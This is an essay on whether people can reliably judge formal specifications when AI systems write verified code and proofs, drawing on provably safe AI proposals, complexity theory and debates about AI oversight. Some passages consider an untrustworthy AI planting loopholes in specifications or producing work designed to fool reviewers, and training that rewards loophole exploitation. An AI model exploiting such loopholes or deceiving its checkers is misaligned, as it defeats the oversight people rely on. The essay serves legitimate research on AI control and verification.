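# Is judging a formal specification easier than producing what it specifies?

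## The claim that people need only check the specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as it should. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only some. The work begins with a formal specification, which states in a mathematical language which behaviours are acceptable. Engineers then build the system and prove that it never behaves in any other way. They have done this for an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, but the method has stayed rare in industry because the proofs take so much labour. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

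Language models can now write programs and, increasingly, proofs. This gives new weight to a proposal from AI safety research for using machines that nobody fully understands or trusts. The machine writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, simple checker verifies the proof. People then have to check only the specification, so the proposal's value depends a good deal on how hard that is.

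### A sorting program

Suppose some people want a program that sorts lists of numbers. Their intent is what they want from the system, whether or not they have put it into words. Here, they want 3, 1, 2 to come back as 1, 2, 3. A first specification might require only that the returned list be in ascending order. In symbols, if the program returns the list r, then r[i] ≤ r[j] for all positions i < j.

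A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. The proof is valid, but the specification has a loophole, meaning a behaviour that it allows but that goes against what was intended. Requiring the returned list to contain exactly the input's items, each as many times as in the input, closes the loophole. If the condition only compared which numbers occur, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one answer for every list of numbers.

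Few programmers would miss the gap in such a familiar case, but the same mistake occurs in less familiar ones. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required that every item in the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it for any inputs because no clause requires the shared items to appear in the result. An automated test of the specification exposed the gap, and replacing a one-way implication with a two-way one fixed it.

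An output is the program, design or plan that someone produces to meet a specification. In the sorting example, the output is the program. The proof is a chain of logical steps that concludes that the program satisfies both conditions. A proof checker checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the checker as a small, trusted program and adds that a person or a machine may construct the proof.

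The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the sorting program, it includes the two conditions, the definitions of "list" and "ascending" they rely on, and the checker. It does not include the program itself, because no valid proof exists for a program that breaks either condition. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) lists three assumptions behind a guarantee of correctness, the first being that the top-level specification matches what people had in mind.

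Verifying an output means establishing that it meets a given specification. A machine can check this because it relates one piece of mathematics to another. Judging a specification, which engineers call validation, is a separate task that involves deciding whether the mathematics captures what people want. A proof that an output meets its specification can be valid even when the specification doesn't capture what people want.

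*AuXSpec* (2026) contains a clear case of that. Its test set has 300 programming problems, each with a postcondition (a condition that a program's result must satisfy) and a runnable version of the postcondition. One author, who had experience with the proof language Lean, reviewed all 300. Of the 14 specification errors found, 9 were found only in this human review. Each of those 9 already had a proof that the runnable version agreed with the postcondition. The proof held because the runnable version correctly checked the postcondition as written, but the postcondition itself was wrong. Since only one person reviewed the set, it may contain more errors of this kind.

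### The proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, set out the proposal as a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They start from the point that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. If a proof passes the checker, then, it does not matter who wrote it or with what motive. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's thesis of 1998: software that carries within it a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. Secure hardware would refuse to run anything else. Producing such code takes four steps:

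1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Create the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Generate a proof that the code meets the specification.

Traditionally, people did all of this. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that machine learning already discovers how to do many tasks, such as translation, better than people can, though it leaves the knowledge locked inside a neural network. They call writing the code and writing the proof the two really hard steps, and they want AI to take over both. They want people to remain responsible for the specification, with AGI helping to ensure that it includes every desirable property.

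Machine help with writing the specification deserves more attention than it gets. An untrustworthy machine can do little harm by writing proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones. But if the same machine helps write the specification and leaves a loophole in it, the checker will not detect it. People would have to catch the loophole themselves or find some other safeguard.

The case is strong for the proofs. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so finding one can be extremely hard. Checking one is much easier. MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. In a list of questions and answers at the end of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro respond to the worry that people could never understand proofs about systems as complicated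 as large language models. They write that people need to understand only the specifications and the proof checker. Their next answer omits the specifications and says that people merely need to understand the checker's code.

A better-known passage also leaves out the need to check the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the proposal from programs to AI systems that act in the world. It calls for a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It also ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, with proofs concise enough for people to read at the top. A footnote explains why formal proofs need not reach that level. Discovering an algorithm with a proof of compliance is much harder than verifying it, just as finding a needle in a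 haystack is much harder than confirming that it is a needle, and the verification takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. On this account, people need to understand only the verifier's simple code, not the system or the proof.

The needle comparison fits the proof, but it relies on everyone already knowing what a needle is. In the proposal, the specification has to supply that description, and if the description is wrong, the checker would accept the wrong object every time.

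In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) used the needle again to explain what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the code and the proof, and a 300-line Python program checks the result. He reported that AI systems succeeded on 27% of such tasks in Lean, 44% in the programming language Rust and 82% in Dafny, and he expected quick improvement. These rates measure how often the AI's code provably met the specification it was given, so a loophole in the specification would not count as a failure.

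ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has since given specifications a major place in its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed guardrails and specifications. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and redirected the programme towards tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work at scale, with applications focused initially on cybersecurity.

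Ammann writes that when machines find and check proofs on a much larger scale, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to study and audit these carefully. The assumptions matter as much as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that could be used to make pathogens. Any proof about the system assumes a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. If that model is wrong, the system may let a dangerous sequence through even if the proof holds.

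One part of ARIA's programme is about how people and AI should work together on specifications. Ammann wants authoring tools that would let teams move back and forth between informal intent and formal statements, and elicitation tools that would help people state their goals when their knowledge is tacit or scattered among several parties. She also wants auditing tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people can have justified confidence in what the proofs rest on. If this part of the programme succeeds, she writes, a small human team could reliably steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents.

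Another part concerns whose intent a specification should capture. A specification for a power grid, for example, reflects a choice about how much risk of failure is acceptable. The people the grid serves may disagree about that choice, so judging the specification involves more than reading it correctly. Ammann plans research on how diverse groups could deliberate over such choices, and on formal bargaining methods for combining their preferences when information about those preferences is incomplete.

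### The argument in four premises

The case for leaving people only the specification can be put as four premises:

1. Proofs are cheap to check, even when they are very hard to find.
2. People therefore need not understand the output or its proof.
3. What is left for people to check is the specification.
4. Judging the specification is easier than producing or inspecting the output.

If all four hold, people can rely on systems they could not have built or understood, and the human effort required remains manageable.

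There is good evidence that proofs are easy to check, at least when they are written in a formal language. People therefore don't need to understand the output, as long as the rest of the trusted base is sound. That condition can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. The premise that only the specification remains to be checked is acceptable if "specification" includes the definitions it uses and, for systems that act in the world, the world model. People also need to examine the checker, but they can do this once and use it for every later proof.

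The other three premises do not support the fourth. A 300-line checker makes it easy to learn whether a program meets a specification, but it does not make the specification easier to judge. The fourth premise also conflates two comparisons. A specification might be far easier to judge than ten thousand lines of generated code are to read, yet harder to judge than the code was to produce, once a machine can produce it in minutes. If the premise is false, people should still put their effort into the specification, because an error there would go unnoticed, but they would have no reason to expect the effort to be small.

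### Who holds the fourth premise

Writers on software engineering come closest to stating the premise outright. *AfterVibe* (2026) presents a method for automatically recovering specifications from "vibe coding" sessions, in which a developer directs an AI by conversation and hardly looks at the code. The paper envisages people inspecting "abstract, readable statements of intent" instead of large amounts of machine-generated code. This is very nearly the claim that judging a specification is easier than inspecting the code it specifies. The paper leaves it to future work to study whether people can in fact review such specifications in place of the code.

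*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that reviewers audit the specification instead of every line of generated code, on the grounds that an error in the specification passes into every implementation a machine generates from it. This is a good reason to think that judging specifications matters more than reading code, but it does not address whether judging them is easier.

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) offers a little practical evidence from a case study of online banking software. The generated code was never inspected line by line. Instead, the study relied on review of the specification, a proof that a conservation condition always holds, and checks while the program ran. Once the specification had been reviewed, the first code generated appeared correct, in the sense that the logged output of simulations showed the expected behaviour. The same condition and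 its proof carried over when the program was extended from one-time to scheduled operations. However, when specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections. The paper presents these results as case-study evidence, not controlled measurement. That seems right, because without a comparison group or an independent search for errors in the specification, the study cannot show how many errors the review missed.

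Kleppmann makes a claim similar to the fourth premise, but he compares writing a specification with writing a proof, whereas the premise compares judging a specification with producing or inspecting an output. He accepts that once proofs become automatic, the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly, and that reading and writing specifications takes expertise and careful thought. He then calls writing the specification "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand", which is plausible given the figures for seL4. But the hand-written proof would be a less useful comparison in the future he predicts, in which hardly anyone writes proofs by hand.

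Tegmark and Omohundro mostly imply the premise rather than state it. They say that people need to understand only the specifications and the checker, and they place the hard work in the code and the proof. They call one security specification, about logging in without valid credentials, quite easy to write. They don't say this about requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct", which they set aside in favour of easier targets. Which principles for AI people can make precise enough to serve as specifications is, on their list, an open problem.

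It is less clear whether Dalrymple and colleagues accept the premise. They imply it when they argue that outside observers and regulators can audit concrete safety specifications, which would make democratic oversight easier. They also note that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy for playing chess well. This would support the premise if it carried over to specifications, but their remark is about world models, and they call it an empirical question in any given domain whether the model or the policy is easier to make interpretable. They treat safety specifications themselves as a serious technical challenge. They say that writing them is routine for automated controllers but becomes harder in more open-ended settings, where a specification may have to define something as vague as harm. They hope that AI will help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and generating cases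 in which two candidates differ.

Ammann and Lahiri treat people's ability to judge specifications as a research problem. Ammann's plans for auditing would have little point if people could already do this well, and she says the benefits depend on the research succeeding. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, explicitly calls validating specifications the central bottleneck in getting reliable code from AI. His reason is that tests can check program code independently, but only the user can say whether a generated specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Lahiri suggests partly automated measures of quality and brief, well-chosen questions to the user.

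Some writers doubt that judging a specification is easier than producing what it specifies. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that formal verification only moves the need for absolute precision to the specification, and that writing specifications probably takes much more thought per line than writing code. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* adds that some specifications are very long. Verifying a C compiler, for example, requires a formal description of what every C program means. It argues that long specifications can have bugs, as long pieces of code do, because a specification in a proof language is not very different from a program. These objections are strongest where the specification is nearly as long as the output. The two conditions for sorting could take a reader ten times as much thought per line as the code of a sorting program and still take less time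 to judge, because there are only two of them.

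## When checking is easier than producing

The fourth premise is appealing largely because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. Computer scientists have made part of this observation precise, but the precise version holds only under certain conditions. Much of the dispute about AI oversight is over how often real tasks meet those conditions.

### Sudoku and the class NP

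A Sudoku puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid with some numbers printed in it. The solver fills the empty cells so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each number from 1 to 9 exactly once. Checking a completed grid means going through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed numbers are unchanged. Finding the completed grid is harder. A puzzle with 30 printed numbers has 51 empty cells, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, a number with 49 digits.

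Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, and a computer finishes a newspaper puzzle in well under a second. But as grids get larger, checking time grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the time known methods need to solve the hardest grids grows exponentially.

The theory of computation describes this with two classes of problem. A problem, in this sense, is a yes-or-no question that someone can ask about any input of a given kind, such as "does this grid have a solution?" It belongs to P if some algorithm answers it for every input in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of extra evidence that is short and quick to check. More exactly, there must be a polynomial-time checking procedure V and a polynomial p such that, for every input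 x:

the answer for x is "yes" if and only if V(x, c) accepts for some certificate c no longer than p(|x|).

For Sudoku, x is the puzzle, c is the completed grid and V is the routine that checks the rows, columns and boxes. The definition requires short evidence only when the answer is "yes". Nobody knows a form of short evidence that would always show that a large grid has no solution.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is one of those problems. A proof would not show that every problem in NP is hard, since sorting is in NP too, or that typical inputs are hard, since the claim concerns the worst case. It would also leave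 open everything outside NP, where quick checking is not guaranteed.

Factoring is the best-known practical example of a problem whose answers seem easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but a person who starts from 8,633 and tries the primes in order fails 23 times before reaching 89. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, scales this up to two primes of 1,000 digits each, where checking takes a split second and finding the factors is practically impossible. Internet security relies on that difference. If P = NP, factoring would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* warns that the digital economy would then become vulnerable to collapse. A proof that P ≠ NP, however, would not rule out a fast way to factor.

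The proposal for provably safe AI fits the definition of NP well, as long as proofs stay within a reasonable length. The input x is a program together with its specification, the certificate c is the proof, and V is the proof checker. Because the specification is part of the input, the checker takes it as given, like the printed numbers in a Sudoku.

### Four tasks that share a name

People use "verification" for at least four tasks, and much of the disagreement about whether verification is easy comes from moving between them.

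| Task | What the checker receives | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a certificate | An object, and evidence that it has some property | Cheap, if the evidence is short and in a form that can be checked mechanically |
| Deciding a property without a certificate | The object alone | Anything from trivial to impossible |
| Confirming a reported flaw | The object, and a pointer to the supposed flaw | Usually cheap |
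| Establishing that no flaw exists | The object, and a claim that covers every case | Usually hard, unless someone supplies a proof |

Factoring shows the difference between the top two rows. A person can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. For someone given only the product, no known method of checking that it has exactly two prime factors is much better than factoring it. Checking becomes easy if the two primes are supplied as a certificate, even though the number and the property being checked are the same.

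The evidence also has to be in a form that a machine can check. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Kempe's proof was a certificate, but he wrote it in ordinary mathematical prose, so readers had to rely on their own understanding to judge it. If he had written it in a formal language, a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

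Heawood's discovery also illustrates the third row, because he gave an example on which Kempe's method failed, and others could work through it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on the same difference in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He observes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but if a second language model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been.

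Confirming a flaw is a case of checking a certificate. An input that makes the code misbehave is evidence for the claim "this code has a bug". The claim "this code has no bug" is about all inputs, so no single input can support it. The corresponding complexity class is co-NP, which contains problems where a "no" answer has a short certificate but a "yes" answer may not. For programs, formal verification replaces a search through all inputs with a proof about all inputs, which turns the hardest row of the table into the easiest, but only once somebody has stated formally what counts as a bug.

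### Wentworth's counterexample

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued that people infer too much from P ≠ NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the claim that verification is easier than generation in NP covers only problems where verification is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

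His counterexample uses the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved this by contradiction. Suppose a procedure H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Then one could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H's result is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H's result is that it doesn't, so H is wrong in this case and no such procedure can exist.

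The complete record of a halting program's run is a kind of certificate that the program halts. But no computable function of the program's length bounds the length of that record, so the certificate can be far too long to use. This is why the definition of NP requires certificates to be short.

Several commenters on the post objected that the comparison is uneven, because the generator has to produce only one halting program of its choice, while the verifier must handle every possible program. If the generator also had to list all the programs that halt, it would fail too. One commenter pointed out that when the question is fixed and people can choose what counts as a certificate, checking is never harder than solving, because the checker can always solve the problem from scratch. P ≠ NP is the stronger claim that for some questions, a certificate makes checking far easier than any method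 of solving.

This objection is correct, but the example still applies. A person who hands work to a machine is often in the verifier's position, checking an object that somebody else chose.

### Refusing what one cannot check

The more practical respondents asked whether the checker has to accept that position at all. Wentworth's main opponent in the discussion compared the halting problem to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which anyone can do by making one twelve inches tall. Judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but a person who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asked for a halting program and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for a different program.

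Another commenter wanted the producer to have to prove its claims. The generator in the halting example offers no support for its claim. If it had to supply a proof with each program, and the checker rejected any program whose proof was too hard to follow, checking would be easy by construction. Many halting programs would pass, including every program without loops or recursive calls. Proof-carrying code works on this principle, and websites apply a rougher form of it. A different commenter noted that it is difficult to decide whether arbitrary HTML is harmless, so most sites limit users to a restricted format in which harm is much easier to rule out.

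These replies answer the halting example as far as delegation goes, because a person who delegates needs one acceptable program, not a verdict on all programs. Refusal makes this approach less general, though. The machine has to find a solution that is both good and easy to certify, and for some tasks such a solution may be much harder to find, or may not exist.

Refusal also depends on the checker noticing that something is doubtful. A commenter on a later post of Wentworth's distinguished two kinds of hard-to-check work. Sometimes the reviewer is unsure and can reject the work or ask for an explanation, but sometimes the reviewer feels sure and has overlooked something, so neither response is prompted. The commenter believed that a good reviewer rarely overlooks errors, but this needs evidence, particularly when the work comes from a system that may be trying to produce errors the reviewer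 will miss.

### Adversaries and claims about every case

Wentworth's answer centred on adversaries. He thought the halting example points to cases where the verifier must work for every input and somebody may be searching for inputs that fool it. Asking for another attempt then looks less promising, because the adversary is looking for work that will fool both the person and their test. He suggested that an unrepresentative sample gives people the impression that checking is easier than producing. Work that is easy to check is also the easiest to outsource, so it makes up most of the outsourced work they see.

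His opponent had argued from everyday experience that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that catching fraud often takes a tiny fraction of the effort of committing it. Wentworth replied that this is true only because reviewers and investigators are allowed to miss things. If missing an error in a paper were punishable by death, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The opponent answered that if making an error carried the same penalty, nobody would feel competent to write a paper either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation to AI work.

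The two were applying different standards of success. A checker that catches a fair share of bad work can keep producers mostly honest when mistakes are tolerable and repeated dealings are possible, but even catching most errors is not enough when a single miss is disastrous. Formal guarantees are meant for that second case, so Wentworth's standard is more relevant to safety specifications, even if his opponent is right about a great deal of ordinary work.

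Wentworth and his opponent came closest to an empirical test when they discussed security flaws. Both agreed that deciding whether arbitrary software is secure is harder than writing secure software. The opponent's explanation was that the defender has to check everywhere because an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere. But he argued that in practice a correct vulnerability report is easy to confirm, and that people will have AI systems to produce such reports. He challenged Wentworth to give an example of a vulnerability that is really hard to verify once someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after an explanation.

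Wentworth answered that nobody should expect to notice counterexamples of this kind, since a flaw that is hard to verify is also hard to recognise as a counterexample. He pointed to juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people often cannot tell which of two lawyers has exposed a real error. Another commenter found the analogy weak, because juries can also go wrong by misunderstanding or ignoring the legal criteria. The opponent replied more convincingly that software offers a way to settle such disputes. If Alice says a system has a hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can demonstrate the hole by breaking in.

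That reply works well where an attack has a visible result, but it covers only confirming flaws and leaves open whether any remain. A third participant raised this problem. An AI reports a flaw, people fix it, and the AI reports another, but repeating this never gives people a reason to believe a claim that everything is now in order. The reply also requires everyone to agree on what counts as a successful attack, as they generally do for a break-in. Demonstrating a loophole in a specification shows only that the specification allows the behaviour, so people must still judge whether the behaviour is unacceptable.

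### Choosing a refrigerator

The dispute resumed in June 2024, when Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, tried to trace his differences with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to one belief. He wrote that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, and therefore expects people to be able to delegate AI safety research to AI. Wentworth expects the person delegating to be the bottleneck, because people do not know what to pay attention to. As evidence, he said that if he researched any of his household goods in depth, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. In the comments he gave the examples of chairs, desks and screens, whose owners adjust without noticing, get a sore neck hours later and struggle to work out why. Manufacturers supply the properties of a chair that are easy to check,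 but those are not all the properties that matter.

Commenters who knew Christiano's views disputed the description. One said that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy, and that he regards hiring as a hard case. Another, who described Christiano as agreeing with the point, distinguished the claim that verification is easy in absolute terms from the claim that it is easier than generation. The household examples bear only on the first claim. Hidden faults in a refrigerator would count against the second only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the faults.

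The distinction matters for the fourth premise, which is also a comparison. Judging a specification could be easier than producing the output and still be too hard for people to do reliably. Wentworth's concern still applies in that case. He maintained that a single property that is both necessary for survival and hard to verify is enough to prevent people from outsourcing safety work for that system, however many other properties are easy to verify.

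A commenter then asked Wentworth whether he still believed that P ≠ NP. He said yes, while putting a 10–15% probability on P = NP, but added that most real-world problems lie outside NP. Suppose he wants the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. To put this problem in NP, he would have to write a formal test that a refrigerator passes if and only if it is the best one for him, and he has no idea how to do that. Even a perfect simulation of him would not supply the test, because his long-term values differ from both what he says he values and what his choices reveal.

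He added a variant very close to the subject of specifications, in which an AI hands him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best for him. He still cannot tell whether to accept the conclusion, because he does not understand his own values well enough to know whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. A proof checker could confirm every step but would not help him judge those assumptions. He similarly claimed that formal verification tools could in principle show that a contractor's code does what he wants, but that in practice stating what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. He gave no measurements for this, and it is surely false of some programs, such as sorting programs.

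In the most useful reply, a commenter thought that the word "problem" was causing the confusion. Complexity theory deals with formally stated questions, some of which are harder than anything in NP, such as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Anyone can describe a slow procedure for that, which is to try every combination and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for choosing a refrigerator. If Wentworth could write down a polynomial-time function that scored each refrigerator by his values, the problem would be in P and therefore trivial, because he could score every model on sale and buy the one with the highest score.

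It is therefore misleading to say that choosing a refrigerator is too hard to be in NP, because it is not yet a computation. Faster computers, better algorithms or a proof that P = NP would not help. In other examples from the exchange, the problem is missing information. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that gets a single trial. If the product fails, a worker cannot tell from the failure whether his own part was sound, even though that question has a definite answer.

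### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, published in 2025, approached the subject from the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning a model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones, so the training needs something that can score answers. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI learns a task more easily the easier its solutions are to check, and that the two rise in proportion. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

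1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Solutions can be ranked by quality, so that the reward is a matter of degree.

Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons, a problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on by proposing and scoring candidates. "Law" is a strong word for a generalisation from the recent history of benchmarks. Wei himself notes that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the benchmarks that AI has mastered were already selected for easy checking.

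Wei does not claim that checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

He also observes that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests lets a machine check a program that would be tedious to read. A formal specification is an extreme case, because once it exists, a proof checker can verify any number of candidate programs quickly and without noise. That helps explain why AI systems have improved at writing verified code. But the work has shifted to writing the specification, and the fourth condition now depends on how well that is done. If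 the specification has a loophole, the reward no longer tracks what people wanted, and training will favour programs that exploit the loophole whenever those are easier to find.

Wei writes that engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can see that pictures load and messages arrive. But a site that works properly also keeps private messages from a stranger who sends it an unusual request, and a layperson would not see whether it does.

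### The gap inside a language model

Machine-learning researchers have turned the generation–verification gap into something they can measure. Yuda Song and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Mind the Gap* (2024), a study of whether language models can improve by judging their own answers. A model produces many answers to each question and then scores them itself. The researchers give more weight to the answers with high scores, or discard the rest, and compare the average quality before and after. If J(f) is the average quality of the model's answers and J(f′) is the average after this selection, the gap is

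J(f′) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, and 55% of the answers it selects are correct. The gap is 15 percentage points. A relative version divides those 15 points by the 60 points of possible improvement, which gives 25%. Song and colleagues reported that a version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the models, though the models they tested are now old.

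The measured gap is the accuracy that an imperfect checker adds, whereas the complexity class NP concerns the resources that a perfect checker needs. Checking an answer can therefore take far fewer resources than producing it and still add no accuracy, if the model cannot check reliably. A weak model that misreads rows and columns will gain nothing from checking its own Sudoku grids, even though a few lines of ordinary code would check them perfectly. Checking is also likely to add little on simple questions of fact, because a model that does not know the year of a battle has few means of recognising the right year among its own guesses.

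A positive gap also does not mean that the checking is good. In the example above, selection improves the model's accuracy, but 45% of the selected answers are still wrong. That improvement may be valuable for training, where small gains accumulate over many rounds. But someone who has to accept or reject a single safety specification needs to know how often the checker approves a bad one, which the gap does not measure.

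Measuring the gap also requires knowing which answers are correct. Researchers can calculate J for mathematics problems because they know the right answers, and for programs because they can run tests. For specifications, they would first need reliable judgments of which ones capture intent.

### What a task needs

For checking to be reliably easier than producing, a task has to meet five conditions:

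1. Someone has stated the question precisely enough to settle which answers are right. Choosing a refrigerator by one's long-term values fails here.
2. A right answer comes with short evidence, or is itself short evidence. The diet of bison and broccoli fails, because the evidence takes years to gather.
3. The checker accepts no evidence for a wrong answer, even when the producer designed that evidence to deceive. A proof checker meets this condition, and a person reading a proof in prose may not.
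4. The checker can refuse whatever it cannot follow, and the producer can find something acceptable that it can follow. Without this, the checker is back with the halting problem.
5. Finding the answer takes work that the evidence allows the checker to skip. Adding two long numbers fails, because the checker has to do the sum again.

Checking a proof about a program meets all five conditions when the proof was hard to find. Judging the specification has trouble meeting the first, because "this captures what people want" is not a formal statement and there is no oracle for intent to settle it.

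## What it would take to check a specification against intent

A specification and the intent behind it are easiest to compare as sets of behaviours. A behaviour here is an input together with what the system does in response. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, A the set that the people concerned would find acceptable, and P the set that the program produces. A valid proof establishes that P lies inside S, but people want P to lie inside A. The proof gives them that if S also lies inside A, because then

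P ⊆ S ⊆ A.

Safety therefore requires S ⊆ A, which holds exactly when the specification has no loopholes. Full faithfulness requires S = A, so the specification must also allow everything people would accept. Some requirements, such as treating job applicants consistently, concern many cases at once. For those, a behaviour must mean the system's responses to all inputs taken together.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification asks for whole numbers m and n such that m × n = C. Given 14, the user expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, and it would return 1 and C for any other number. The program can still be proved correct, because the specification doesn't exclude 1. When Smith adds that neither factor may be 1, the next program returns −1 and −14.

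For the input 14, the first specification allows eight ordered pairs, and only (2, 7) and (7, 2) are in A. Ruling out 1 removes two of the other six, and the remaining four are negative. Requiring both numbers to be positive removes those, so S and A match for 14. For 13, however, no pair satisfies the specification. S ⊆ A still holds, but only because S is empty. No program can meet a specification that allows no response to an input, so a useful specification must also allow at least one behaviour for every input. The user never said what the program should do with 13.

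Specifications for physical things can be too loose and too strict at once. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract so precise that the buyer would be happy with anything that met it. A first draft might ask for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit of 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. This draft allows a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door, so that behaviour is in S but not in A. It also rules out good refrigerators, because none stays below 6 degrees when unplugged or with a running toaster inside. The contract could add conditions on proper use, but proper use would then have to be specified too.

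### Every definition of A is another specification

A prover could establish S ⊆ A if somebody gave it a formal definition of A. But that definition, A₁, is itself a specification, so a proof that S ⊆ A₁ is only useful if A₁ ⊆ A. Proving that would take a further definition, A₂, and so on. The chain always ends with a formal statement that somebody has to compare with what people want by some means other than proof.

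In *Specifications are necessarily informal*, Le Charlier and Flener (1998) hold that a specification can and must make precise the link between a program, which is formal, and its purpose, which is not. On this view, nobody can write a specification in a strictly formal language, and people can argue for a program's correctness only by non-formal reasoning, which they should make as explicit as possible. Le Charlier and Flener accept most of the arguments for formal methods but reject those that assume specifications could or should be formal.

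This is partly a choice of words. Engineers do write specifications in formal languages, such as the two conditions for sorting, but Le Charlier and Flener reserve the word "specification" for whatever connects such conditions to a purpose. Their position implies that no argument for S ⊆ A can be entirely formal, and the regress supports this.

Smith came to a similar view by thinking about world models. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The designers had not foreseen that the station's radar signals would reflect off the moon as they did that day. Officials assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith argued that a formal specification and a proof would probably not have helped, because the specification and the program would both have relied on the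 same simplified picture of the sky, which left out the moon.

Smith concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and he wanted computer scientists to call it a proof of relative consistency. A failed proof attempt gives no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and in practice engineers usually adjust both until they match. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a mathematical model, but Smith thought nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

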